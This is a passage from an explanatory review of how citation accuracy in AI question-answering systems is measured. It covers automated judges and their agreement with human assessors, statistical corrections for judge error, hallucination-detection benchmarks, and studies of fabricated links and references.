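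One-sided evidence can also produce excellent citation scores in practice. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a biomedical question-answering system that achieved 98.77% citation coverage in an official evaluation, with no citations that contradicted their claims. But the system gave the model only documents selected as supporting evidence, because its developers had built their search for contradicting studies for a different task. These scores therefore don't measure whether the answers left out contrary findings.

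### Whether a benchmark can name the right answer

A single answer key is easiest to justify when the documents settle the question. A program can grade thousands of answers against the key consistently, and a system cannot earn credit by presenting every error as one side of a debate. To treat a question as settled, *DRNOISE* requires that two different sets of records lead to the same answer, that the false document contradict them about the same entities and period, and that the records be complete enough to rule out other answers. A document's style or apparent prestige is not enough.

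Many answer keys do not meet that standard, and some are wrong. An example item in *ClashEval* gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of about 730 kilometres per hour. A model that rejected this figure would lose credit. When Liu, Halfaker and colleagues examined 50 apparent errors by their detector, they attributed 28 to faulty labels in the datasets, some of which were outdated answers.

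A benchmark could instead rank sources by type, such as by always preferring official documents to personal blogs. Schuster and colleagues argue that no such ranking holds in every context, since interest groups can influence institutions, and individuals may know more about what has happened to them. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas a rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would have favored *Pravda*.

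With a graded rubric, a judge assesses the reasons an answer gives instead of applying a fixed ranking. Under the medical-evidence rubric in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), the judge checks whether the supplied material justifies accepting, limiting or rejecting a source. An answer might reasonably exclude a study, for example, because it covered a different group of patients. The judge is told not to favour any type of study automatically, and rejecting the evidence for a claim does not count as proof of the opposite. This approach suits questions like the one about fasting and diabetes, where a single answer key would penalise an honest account of the debate.

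The drawback of grading reasons is that someone has to judge them. Two experts who disagree about fasting may also disagree about whether an answer was right to discount a study, and a judge model may accept any explanation that sounds careful. An answer key is therefore better than a rubric when the facts are clear. Benchmarks can use both, as long as they report the results separately. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) makes a similar distinction between earlier conflict tests with one recoverable answer and those that study how models choose between competing evidence. Its own test uses only conflicts that nobody can resolve.

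It can be hard to tell which kind a question is. The council minutes from 1996 mention the "new" Alder Street library. If an older building on the same street had opened in 1994, all four passages would be right, and the best answer would give both dates and explain the difference. A benchmark could fairly treat 1996 as the correct answer only if its documents ruled out the older building.

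## How far automated judges can be trusted

Judge models produced most of the benchmark scores described so far, and one also labeled which RECOR contexts contained an answer. Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels for a few hundred answers with human labels for the same answers. These comparisons have found many errors in the judges' labels and quite a few in the human labels.

### How a judge labels support

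The simplest judge is an entailment classifier like the one in ALCE. Some classifiers output a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers then choose a cut-off.

A prompted language model reads the statement, the cited passage and written instructions. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o as a judge in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. In their prompt, they warned that fluent answers can contain slight inaccuracies. They also suggested checking whether the statement would be accurate after the words "according to the citation", which turns the AIS test into an instruction. GPT-4o must reply "full support", "partial support" or "no support", without an explanation.

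A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, by majority vote or by averaging. Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of two judges from different developers on FACTS Grounding, because models tend to favour their own responses. A panel is less effective at reducing errors that its members share.

If people's labels are taken as correct, two rates describe a judge that passes or rejects answers:

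- sensitivity = supported answers that the judge passes ÷ all supported answers
- specificity = unsupported answers that the judge rejects ÷ all unsupported answers.

Another common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

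Comparing average scores is not enough to validate a judge, because the averages can match even when the judge and people disagree on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 both graded the answers of a policy chatbot for students on a scale from 0 to 2. For groundedness, the people's average was 1.63 and the judge's was 1.67, but kappa was only 0.40, even in a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The judge was too generous with some answers and too strict with others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. For correctness, the judge was more generous overall (1.44 against 1.24), and kappa was 0.14.

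### GPT-4o against the assessors at TREC

The TREC study, one of the largest comparisons of this kind, covers answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, and the budget was far too small to judge them all, so GPT-4o and the NIST assessors judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. For 22 of the questions, the assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 pairs and could keep or change it.

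| Label | Assessors, from scratch | GPT-4o, same pairs | Assessors, editing | GPT-4o, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 31.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 19.0% |

Assessors who worked from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of pairs. Two raters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 34%, so kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, and in 15.1% of pairs it found partial support where the assessor found none. The track gives half credit for partial support, so the average pair scores 0.53 with the assessors' labels and 0.64 with GPT-4o's.

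The ranking of systems was much less affected. Kendall's τ between the GPT-4o and assessor rankings was above 0.79, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 90% of system pairs. As with nugget scores, the judge is more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular citation supports its claim.

To check which side was wrong when GPT-4o and the human assessor disagreed, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues had another person label a sample of 537 disputed pairs from scratch. Where the original assessor had also worked from scratch, the new person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs, with the assessor on 31%, and with neither on the rest. Where the assessor had edited GPT-4o's labels, the new person agreed with GPT-4o on 52% and with the assessor on 37%.

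If the new person was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessor were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o labelled about 78% of the from-scratch pairs correctly and the assessors about 70%. Both assumptions are doubtful. The new person found full support in half of the disputed pairs, while GPT-4o mostly found partial support and the assessors mostly found none. A single lenient reader would produce the same result. The study is better evidence that a single assessor's label is unreliable than that GPT-4o's label is correct.

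The assessors made some plain mistakes. One marked as unsupported the statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Assessors tended to overlook support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and they occasionally found full support in a passage that offered none, perhaps because they remembered the fact themselves. GPT-4o's mistakes were different: it failed to distinguish police from security specialists, missed claims at the end of a sentence, and gave partial credit to passages that only shared a theme with the claim.

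Another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled the disputed pairs. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the from-scratch pairs and 0.46 on the edited ones, and its kappa with the assessors was below zero on both. On a panel of the two models and an assessor, the models would usually outvote the assessor, but their votes would not be independent.

The following year, the track kept the three labels and the first-citation rule but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Because GPT-OSS 120B is an open-weight model, other researchers can run exactly the same judge later, even if its developer stops offering it.

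### Why edited labels flatter the judge

When assessors could see GPT-4o's label, exact agreement rose from 56% to 72%, and kappa from about 0.33 to 0.57. Some of the increase may be genuine, since an assessor who sees a label of "full support" may look again and find a sentence they had missed. But an unsure assessor may also leave the label as it is, which raises agreement without confirming that the judge was right. The TREC results cannot separate the two effects, and part of the increase could also come from the questions, which differed between the two conditions.

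An experiment on other labelling tasks suggests that a model's suggestions can strongly influence human labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people produced more than 7,000 labels, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. When the researchers used those labels to grade the model, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. These tasks were subjective, and the effect is probably smaller when a passage can settle the question.

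The nugget study from the same TREC track fits this pattern, since GPT-4o's ranking of systems agreed better with the human ranking when people had edited its nuggets than when they had written their own. Editing is a sensible way to save time when the aim is a good set of labels, but at least some people should label answers without seeing the judge's verdict when the aim is to find out how good the judge is.

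### Two judges and 320 answers

Before they chose the judges for the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues tested several models on 320 answers that people had already labelled. They published each judge's precision, recall and accuracy instead of the underlying counts, but the counts follow from those rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 83.33%, which is 210 of 252 grounded answers. Its precision of 85.71% means that it passed 245 answers in total, so 35 of them were not grounded. That leaves 33 ungrounded answers that it rejected, and (210 + 33)/320 gives the published accuracy of 75.94%. (The paper prints the ratio of the two classes as 79:19, apparently a misprint for 79:21.)

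The table gives the derived counts for both chosen judges, and for the three judges of the first version with the original prompt.

| Judge | Grounded answers passed, of 252 | Ungrounded answers passed, of 68 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 249 | 58 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 223 | 48 | 75.9% |
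| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 198 | 49 | 67.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more than half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 accepted about a third, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the good answers (69).

Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the answers were grounded. A judge that passed every answer would be right 78.8% of the time, more often than either of the chosen judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers and still had the highest accuracy of all the judges tested. Cheng and colleagues instead chose their judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers and so penalises a judge that rarely rejects anything.

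Changing the judges can also change a benchmark score. People found 78.8% of the 320 answers to be grounded. The three older judges passed 85.9% on average and the two newer ones 70.3%, so the older panel was about seven points too generous and the newer one about eight points too strict, at least for this mix of answers. The same answers would therefore have scored nearly 16 points lower on the newer version of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone came within about two points of the human figure, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out, as it rejected 42 grounded answers and passed 35 ungrounded ones.

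### Correcting the raw score

If researchers have measured a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let θ be the true share of supported answers and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes some supported answers correctly and some unsupported ones by mistake, so on average

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

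Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Flash passes 70% of one system's answers, and GPT-5 passes 70% of another's. With the error rates from the 320 answers, the corrected scores are

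- Gemini 2.5 Flash: (0.70 + 0.4853 − 1) / (0.8333 + 0.4853 − 1) = 0.1853/0.3186, or about 58%
- GPT-5: (0.70 + 0.6765 − 1) / (0.7262 + 0.6765 − 1) = 0.3765/0.4027, or about 93%.

The same raw score can mean very different things from different judges, because each judge uses a different part of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 51% of answers from a system whose answers were never supported, and 83% from a perfect system. For GPT-5, the range is 32% to 73%, so 70% is close to the highest score any system could get. Because both ranges are narrow, a real difference of ten points between two systems shows up as only three or four points in the raw scores.

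These corrections do not apply directly to the scores on the FACTS leaderboard, which average the two judges and also count evasive responses as failures. They are also very uncertain. The specificity of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, comes from 68 answers, so its 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. When the number of judged answers is very large, the only uncertainty left is in the judge's error rates, and the variance of the corrected score is approximately

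[(1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported answers that people labelled. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 75% for the first system and from 81% to 100% for the second. Judging a million more answers would not make either interval narrower.

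More human labels would reduce the variance, and the formula shows which kind to collect. For the system at 58%, about three-quarters of the variance comes from the 68 unsupported answers. For the system at 93%, nearly all of it comes from the supported answers, because GPT-5 rejects so many of them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then spending the rest of the budget on whichever kind of answer contributes more to the variance.

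People who can label 320 answers to check a judge could instead label 320 of the system's own answers. For a system at 58%, the margin of error would then be about five points either way, compared with about 17 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above roughly 85% and the system's true score is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

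The judges on FACTS Grounding fall well short of that standard. Correcting their scores could still save work if the same human labels were used for many systems.

### Sharing one calibration across models

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new answers contain a different share of good ones, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that measuring the error rates once and applying them to every model can reverse a comparison between them.

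Fiedler had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimated difference in points, where a negative number means Qwen appears better.

| Estimate of the difference | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
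|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, a calibration for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a calibration for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |

With a shared calibration, the correction made the error larger, and the 95% intervals were entirely below zero, so a researcher would have confidently reported that the worse model was better. A separate calibration for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were around 100 points wide or more, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++, a newer method, starts from the score people gave to a sample of the model's answers and adjusts it with the judge's labels, which get less weight the worse the judge is. It got the direction of the difference right but estimated it to be about three times too large.

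The problem was that both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's. Fiedler measures this accuracy with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is also the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma 3.

Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the calibration. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a J of 0.32 on the 320 FACTS answers. If it passed one model's answers three points more often than their quality justified, perhaps because of their style, the correction would turn this into an advantage of more than nine points.

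Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a reason not to share a calibration, but a shared calibration can still mislead when the difference is small. On the mathematics questions, the models were almost tied and the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared calibration put Qwen clearly ahead, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

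The size of these errors may not carry over to judging whether sources support an answer, because both judges graded exam answers for correctness and Fiedler chose biology as an example of failure. The cause could easily carry over, however, since one model may quote its sources while another paraphrases them heavily, and a judge is unlikely to check both equally well.

### What a test of judges needs

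Much of the evidence on judges comes from benchmarks for hallucination detectors, in which a judge must find the unsupported answers in a labelled set. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven requirements for such benchmarks. None of the 23 existing benchmarks it examines meets all seven.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations that arose naturally | Errors written on request are easier to detect |
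| Test labels that people have verified | Otherwise the benchmark rewards agreement with another model |
| Long contexts | Real systems use them, and errors in them are harder to spot |
| Training labels with realistic mistakes | Developers often train detectors on imperfect labels |
| Both contradictions and unsupported additions | A detector may find only one of them |
| Answers from several models | Models make different errors |
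| Several subject areas | A detector that works on one may fail on another |

They built the TRIVIA+ benchmark to meet these requirements. It has 3,224 answers by three models to questions from five existing datasets, and 35% of the answers contain a hallucination. The contexts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. To find more errors for the same amount of labelling, the researchers kept questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the expected one. This selection may leave out some subtle errors.

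Even trained annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sentence. An answer counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences contradicts the context or adds something the context does not mention.

The next table gives F1 scores for finding hallucinated answers on TRIVIA+ and two earlier benchmarks, HaluEval and RAGTruth. In HaluEval, a model wrote the wrong answers on request, whereas the hallucinations in RAGTruth arose naturally.

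| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on each benchmark's labels | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |

The trained detector is almost perfect on HaluEval but mediocre on natural errors, so testing it only on HaluEval would have been badly misleading. The prompted judge does about as well on natural errors without any training, but about 40% of the answers it flagged on TRIVIA+ were fine.

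Every detector did worse on long contexts. The prompted judge's F1 score fell from 0.712 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and the trained judge's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in each group, so length may not explain the whole drop. The average FACTS Grounding document has roughly 10,000 characters, well into the range where these detectors did badly.

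Chen and colleagues also tested grading detectors against labels written by a language model. One detector, a judge prompt with a few worked examples, had an F1 score of 0.929 against the model's labels and 0.692 against the human ones. It mostly made the same errors as the model that wrote the labels, so the test counted those errors as correct. Edited labels have the same problem to a lesser degree.

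Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the first FACTS judges, missed 18% of the hallucinated answers in TRIVIA+ but 72% of the ungrounded answers in the FACTS test (49 of 68). The two tests used different prompts, documents and answers. A judge's error rates therefore have to be measured on the kind of answers it will grade, not taken from a vendor's results on another dataset. Newer judges may well do better than this 2024 model, but the disagreements over GPT-5.4's grades for the student chatbot suggest that the problem remains.

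### More than supported or unsupported

The correction formula assumes that every answer has a true label that people can find. Some disagreement between judges and people comes from sentences that are neither clearly "supported" nor clearly "unsupported". Sarkar and colleagues suggest that a label could record how a statement relates to its source: quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, or support that depends on a further assumption. The Eskerby council minutes (C) can illustrate these relations: "Library repairs approved. The county will pay half and the council's insurer the rest."

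| Statement citing the minutes | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| "Library repairs approved." | Quotation |
| The council agreed to have the library repaired. | Paraphrase |
| The insurer will pay half. | Deduction |
| The council wants to keep the library open. | Induction |
| The insurer paid half. | Depends on the assumption that the payment went ahead |

Most raters would accept the first three statements but could reasonably split over the other two. A yes-or-no label makes that split look like one rater's carelessness or the judge's error, whereas a label for the relation would record what the disagreement is about.

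Questions that ask for an evaluation are harder still. No sentence in a company's quarterly report settles whether the company is doing well, so the system has to choose a criterion, such as revenue growth, and the report may not say that this is the right one. Sarkar and colleagues also leave open how to divide an answer into statements and how to label a statement when its support is spread over several passages and some passages count against it.

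The TREC results support the concern that raters would apply finer labels inconsistently. The track added one label between yes and no, and GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed mainly on that label. Almost any inference depends on some unstated assumption, so raters could use the last category in the table for nearly everything. Sarkar and colleagues therefore want to keep only distinctions that trained raters can make reliably and that help readers. They propose testing this by adding the new labels to existing hallucination datasets.

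Finer labels would also make a judge harder to check. Lee and colleagues describe a version of their correction for more than two categories, which needs the rate at which the judge confuses each category with each of the others. There are two such rates for two categories, and 320 answers were not enough to measure them well. Using the five relations and a category for unsupported statements would mean measuring 30 rates.

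## Checking whether the cited source exists

A program can search the retrieved passages or a catalogue for the *Flood Recovery Review* cited in the Eskerby answer and find that it does not exist, without a judge model. Checks on a citation run in order from those that take the least work to those that take the most.

| Check | How to do it | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The citation is among the retrieved documents | Compare it with the list of search results | A program |
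| The source exists | Open the link or search a database | Usually a program, but a person has to look further if nothing turns up |
| Author, title and year match | Compare them with the database record | A program, with a person for near matches |
| The quoted words occur in the source | Search its text | A program, if it has a clean copy of the text |
| The source supports the statement | Read both | A person or a judge model |

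The operator can check a citation exactly against the search results, because that list is complete. Databases of books and papers have gaps, so a source that a program cannot find there may be fabricated or merely missing from the database. A paper's title may also change between the first draft and publication, which can prevent a match. A citation that is absent from the search results can still appear in a database, if the model cites a real source from its training data.

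The share of citations that lead to an existing source is an upper limit on the share that support their statements, and it can be much higher. In the original Eskerby answer, two of the three citations lead to real passages, but passage B contradicts its sentence and passage D contains only opening hours, so none of the citations supports its sentence. Deleting the last sentence, with its invented review, would raise the existence rate to 100% and leave the support rate at zero.

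### Removing invented links and quotes

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system for staff at Bloomberg that applies the first check and part of the fourth. An earlier version had cited plausible web addresses that did not belong to any retrieved document. In the new system, a model first copies relevant passages and gives the address of each. A program then searches the document at that address for every run of five consecutive words in the passage.

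- If more than 70% of the runs occur there, the program keeps the passage.
- If only some do, it keeps the part that overlaps.
- If none do, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and corrects the address, or drops the passage if it finds no match.

A second call to the model writes the answer from the remaining passages. Kabra and colleagues tested this on about 500 staff questions with two Llama models. With an ordinary prompt, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger one's cited at least one address the search had not returned. Telling the smaller model to cite a source after every sentence raised its share to 54%. With EvidenT, neither model cited any such address.

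Yet only 77% and 93% of the EvidenT answers cited at least one of the sources experts chose for the question. The experts did not list every suitable source, so some of the other answers may also cite suitable ones. The measure is also lenient, because an answer needs only one good citation to pass.

ResearchQA applies the fourth check to quotes from scientific papers by searching for them in the paper's text. Imran and Solanky chose text search over comparing embeddings because an invented quote on the right topic would resemble the real text closely enough to pass an embedding comparison. Some of their questions have a false premise, such as one about the placebo group in a study that had none. A model passes these questions if it refuses to answer or if every passage it quotes occurs in the paper. Pass rates ranged from 47.8% for GPT-OSS 120B to 87.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, though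 the percentages imply only 23 such questions.

A model could pass this test by accepting the false premise and quoting a genuine but irrelevant passage. An earlier rule accepted only quotes from a prepared list, so it failed correct refusals that quoted something else. Replacing that rule raised the scores by about 65 points without any change in the models' behaviour.

### References from memory

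Fabrication is most common when a model has no documents and writes references from memory. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and mid-sized models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and repeated each prompt three times. The models produced 69,557 citations. A program compared each one with three databases and scored it out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The main results count every citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated, but the paper also reports results for a cut-off of 65.

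| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lower cut-off probably gives a much more accurate estimate. A model with web search looked for 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. It also looked for 75 that had scored below 65 and found 8. If these samples are representative, about 17% of all the citations were not real, compared with 42% under the main cut-off. The choice of cut-off also changes how much progress there seems to be. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the rate fell by 34 points with the higher cut-off and by 7 with the lower one.

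All ten models did worse when Naser asked for recent work instead of classic papers. At the higher cut-off, the average rates were 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classic papers. The rates in the table are lower, presumably because they include prompts in which the models chose from a supplied list of papers. Rates also varied by field, from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that models make up fewer references where their training data contain more of the literature.

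Repeating a prompt is an easy way to spot references that may be invented, because real ones are more likely to recur. References that a model gave in only one of the three runs matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice.

Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics but explicitly told them not to cite anything. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that asking for citations causes fabrication. But the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. It does not show what they would do if the prompt didn't mention citations.

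Models invent far fewer citations when they look papers up. OpenScholar is an open-source system for summarising scientific literature, which Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents as a remedy for invented sources. According to figures that Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes from the paper in *Nature*, models such as ChatGPT and Llama gave false citations in 78% to 90% of cases when they had to cite recent work in fields such as computer science and biomedicine, and they made up 78% to 98% of the titles. The researchers found no invented citations in OpenScholar's reviews in those two fields. OpenScholar retrieves papers before it writes, so its references come from a store of real papers, though they may not support the sentences that cite them.

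### Dead links and links that never worked

The effect of web search varies by product. Rao and colleagues collected answers to 100 research questions from ten commercial systems and requested every web address in them. They counted a link as dead if it returned an error or no response, except for "forbidden" errors, which often mean only that a site blocks automated visitors. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine and classified it as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. An archived copy showed that the page had existed and gone offline.

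| System | Links | Dead | No archived copy | Archived but offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

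OpenAI Deep Research had nearly twice GPT-4.1's rate of dead links, but a lower rate of links that appear to be invented. A fresher search index would help with pages that have gone offline, while invented addresses call for software that lets the system cite only pages it has visited. Four OpenAI search models, including the two in the table, together had about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. These models may have written addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

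The two deep research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight other systems. The agents' rate mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the simpler systems. Real pages missing from the archive also count as hallucinated, which makes the rates too high, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds.

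The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a second test, with questions from experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool that performs these lookups, so the models could replace bad links before finishing their answers. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links because of paywalls, blocking and unclear responses. The researchers opened a sample of 600 of these links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each final rate.

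How well the tool works also depends on the model using it. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. Even a model that uses the tool well can replace an invented link with a working one to a page that covers the same subject but doesn't support the statement, and the experiment measured only whether the links worked.

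### When most of the flagged references are real

A lookup can also fail to find a real source. Suppose 2% of 10,000 references are fabricated, and the lookup flags all of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It would flag 690 references, of which 490 would be real.

- Fabricated references flagged: 200
- Real references flagged: 5% of 9,800 = 490
- All references flagged: 690, or 6.9%
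- Share of flagged references that are fabricated: 200/690, or 29%

More generally, if a share π of references is fabricated and the lookup misses a share f of the real ones, the share of flagged references that are fabricated is

π / (π + (1 − π) × f).

If the lookup fails to find 5% of real references (f = 5%), about 90% of the references it can't find are fabricated when 30% of all the references checked are fabricated, but only 4% are when the overall rate is 0.2%. The same lookup could therefore work well on a reference list that a chatbot wrote from memory and be nearly useless for accusing researchers of fabricating references in published papers.

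If f is known, one can calculate the true rate from the flagged share, as with the correction for judge models. With f at 5% and 6.9% of references flagged, the true rate is (6.9% − 5%)/(1 − 5%) = 2%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the lookup missed 4% of real references, the true rate would be 3%, and if it missed 6%, the true rate would be 1%.

A miss rate of 5% would be good by current standards. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight checkers on two sets of references. The first set contains 2,500 fakes, made by altering real references, and 3,586 correct references. The second contains 467 faulty references and 2,889 correct ones, all from actual manuscripts. The table gives results for five of the checkers, calculated from the published counts.

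| Checker | Fakes caught, created set | Real ones flagged, created set | Fakes caught, manuscripts | Real ones flagged, manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the created set but almost half of those from manuscripts, where references are messier and often incomplete. Shi and colleagues argue that their created fakes are realistic because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught the same share of fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out the real references, for which several checkers' results differed greatly between the two sets. Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose models did not reliably search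 the web even when told to.

CiteAudit, their own system, did best by a wide margin. On the manuscripts, 75% of the references it flagged were faulty, but that figure depends on how common faulty references are. If they made up 2% of the set instead of 14%, only 27% of the flagged references would be faulty at the same error rates. A real paper cited with the wrong author or venue also counts as faulty, so not every faulty reference is fabricated.

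False alarms can make a finding entirely wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a real source. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first program had often attached stray text to valid identifiers, so it could not find them. None of the 939 citations it had flagged corresponded to a fabricated reference.

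The 13 that İlter did find show why the third check is necessary. Nine of them combined parts of real publications with invented details. One gave the correct identifier for a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but listed made-up authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the identifier alone would have confirmed that reference. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter had to read the entries to find the rest.

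Checking by hand lowers the count of fabricated references in other audits too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 candidates. The reviewers were deliberately conservative, so some of the other 434 may also be fabricated.

### Invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid the problem of false alarms by estimating a total without deciding which references are fabricated. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which mostly hold papers that have not gone through peer review, and PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. The procedure has four steps:

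1. A program searches for each title in a combined index of two large databases and finds 95.1% of them.
2. A language model removes references to non-academic sources and repairs badly extracted titles, which leaves 1.54% unmatched.
3. The program looks up the rest in Google Scholar and accepts a title if it finds a clear match or if several papers cite the same title.
4. The researchers subtract the share of titles that remained unmatched before language models came into wide use.

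The last step treats the earlier share, which was fairly stable until late 2022, as the normal level of misprints and gaps in the databases. The excess above that level is the estimate of hallucinated citations.

| Archive | Estimated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
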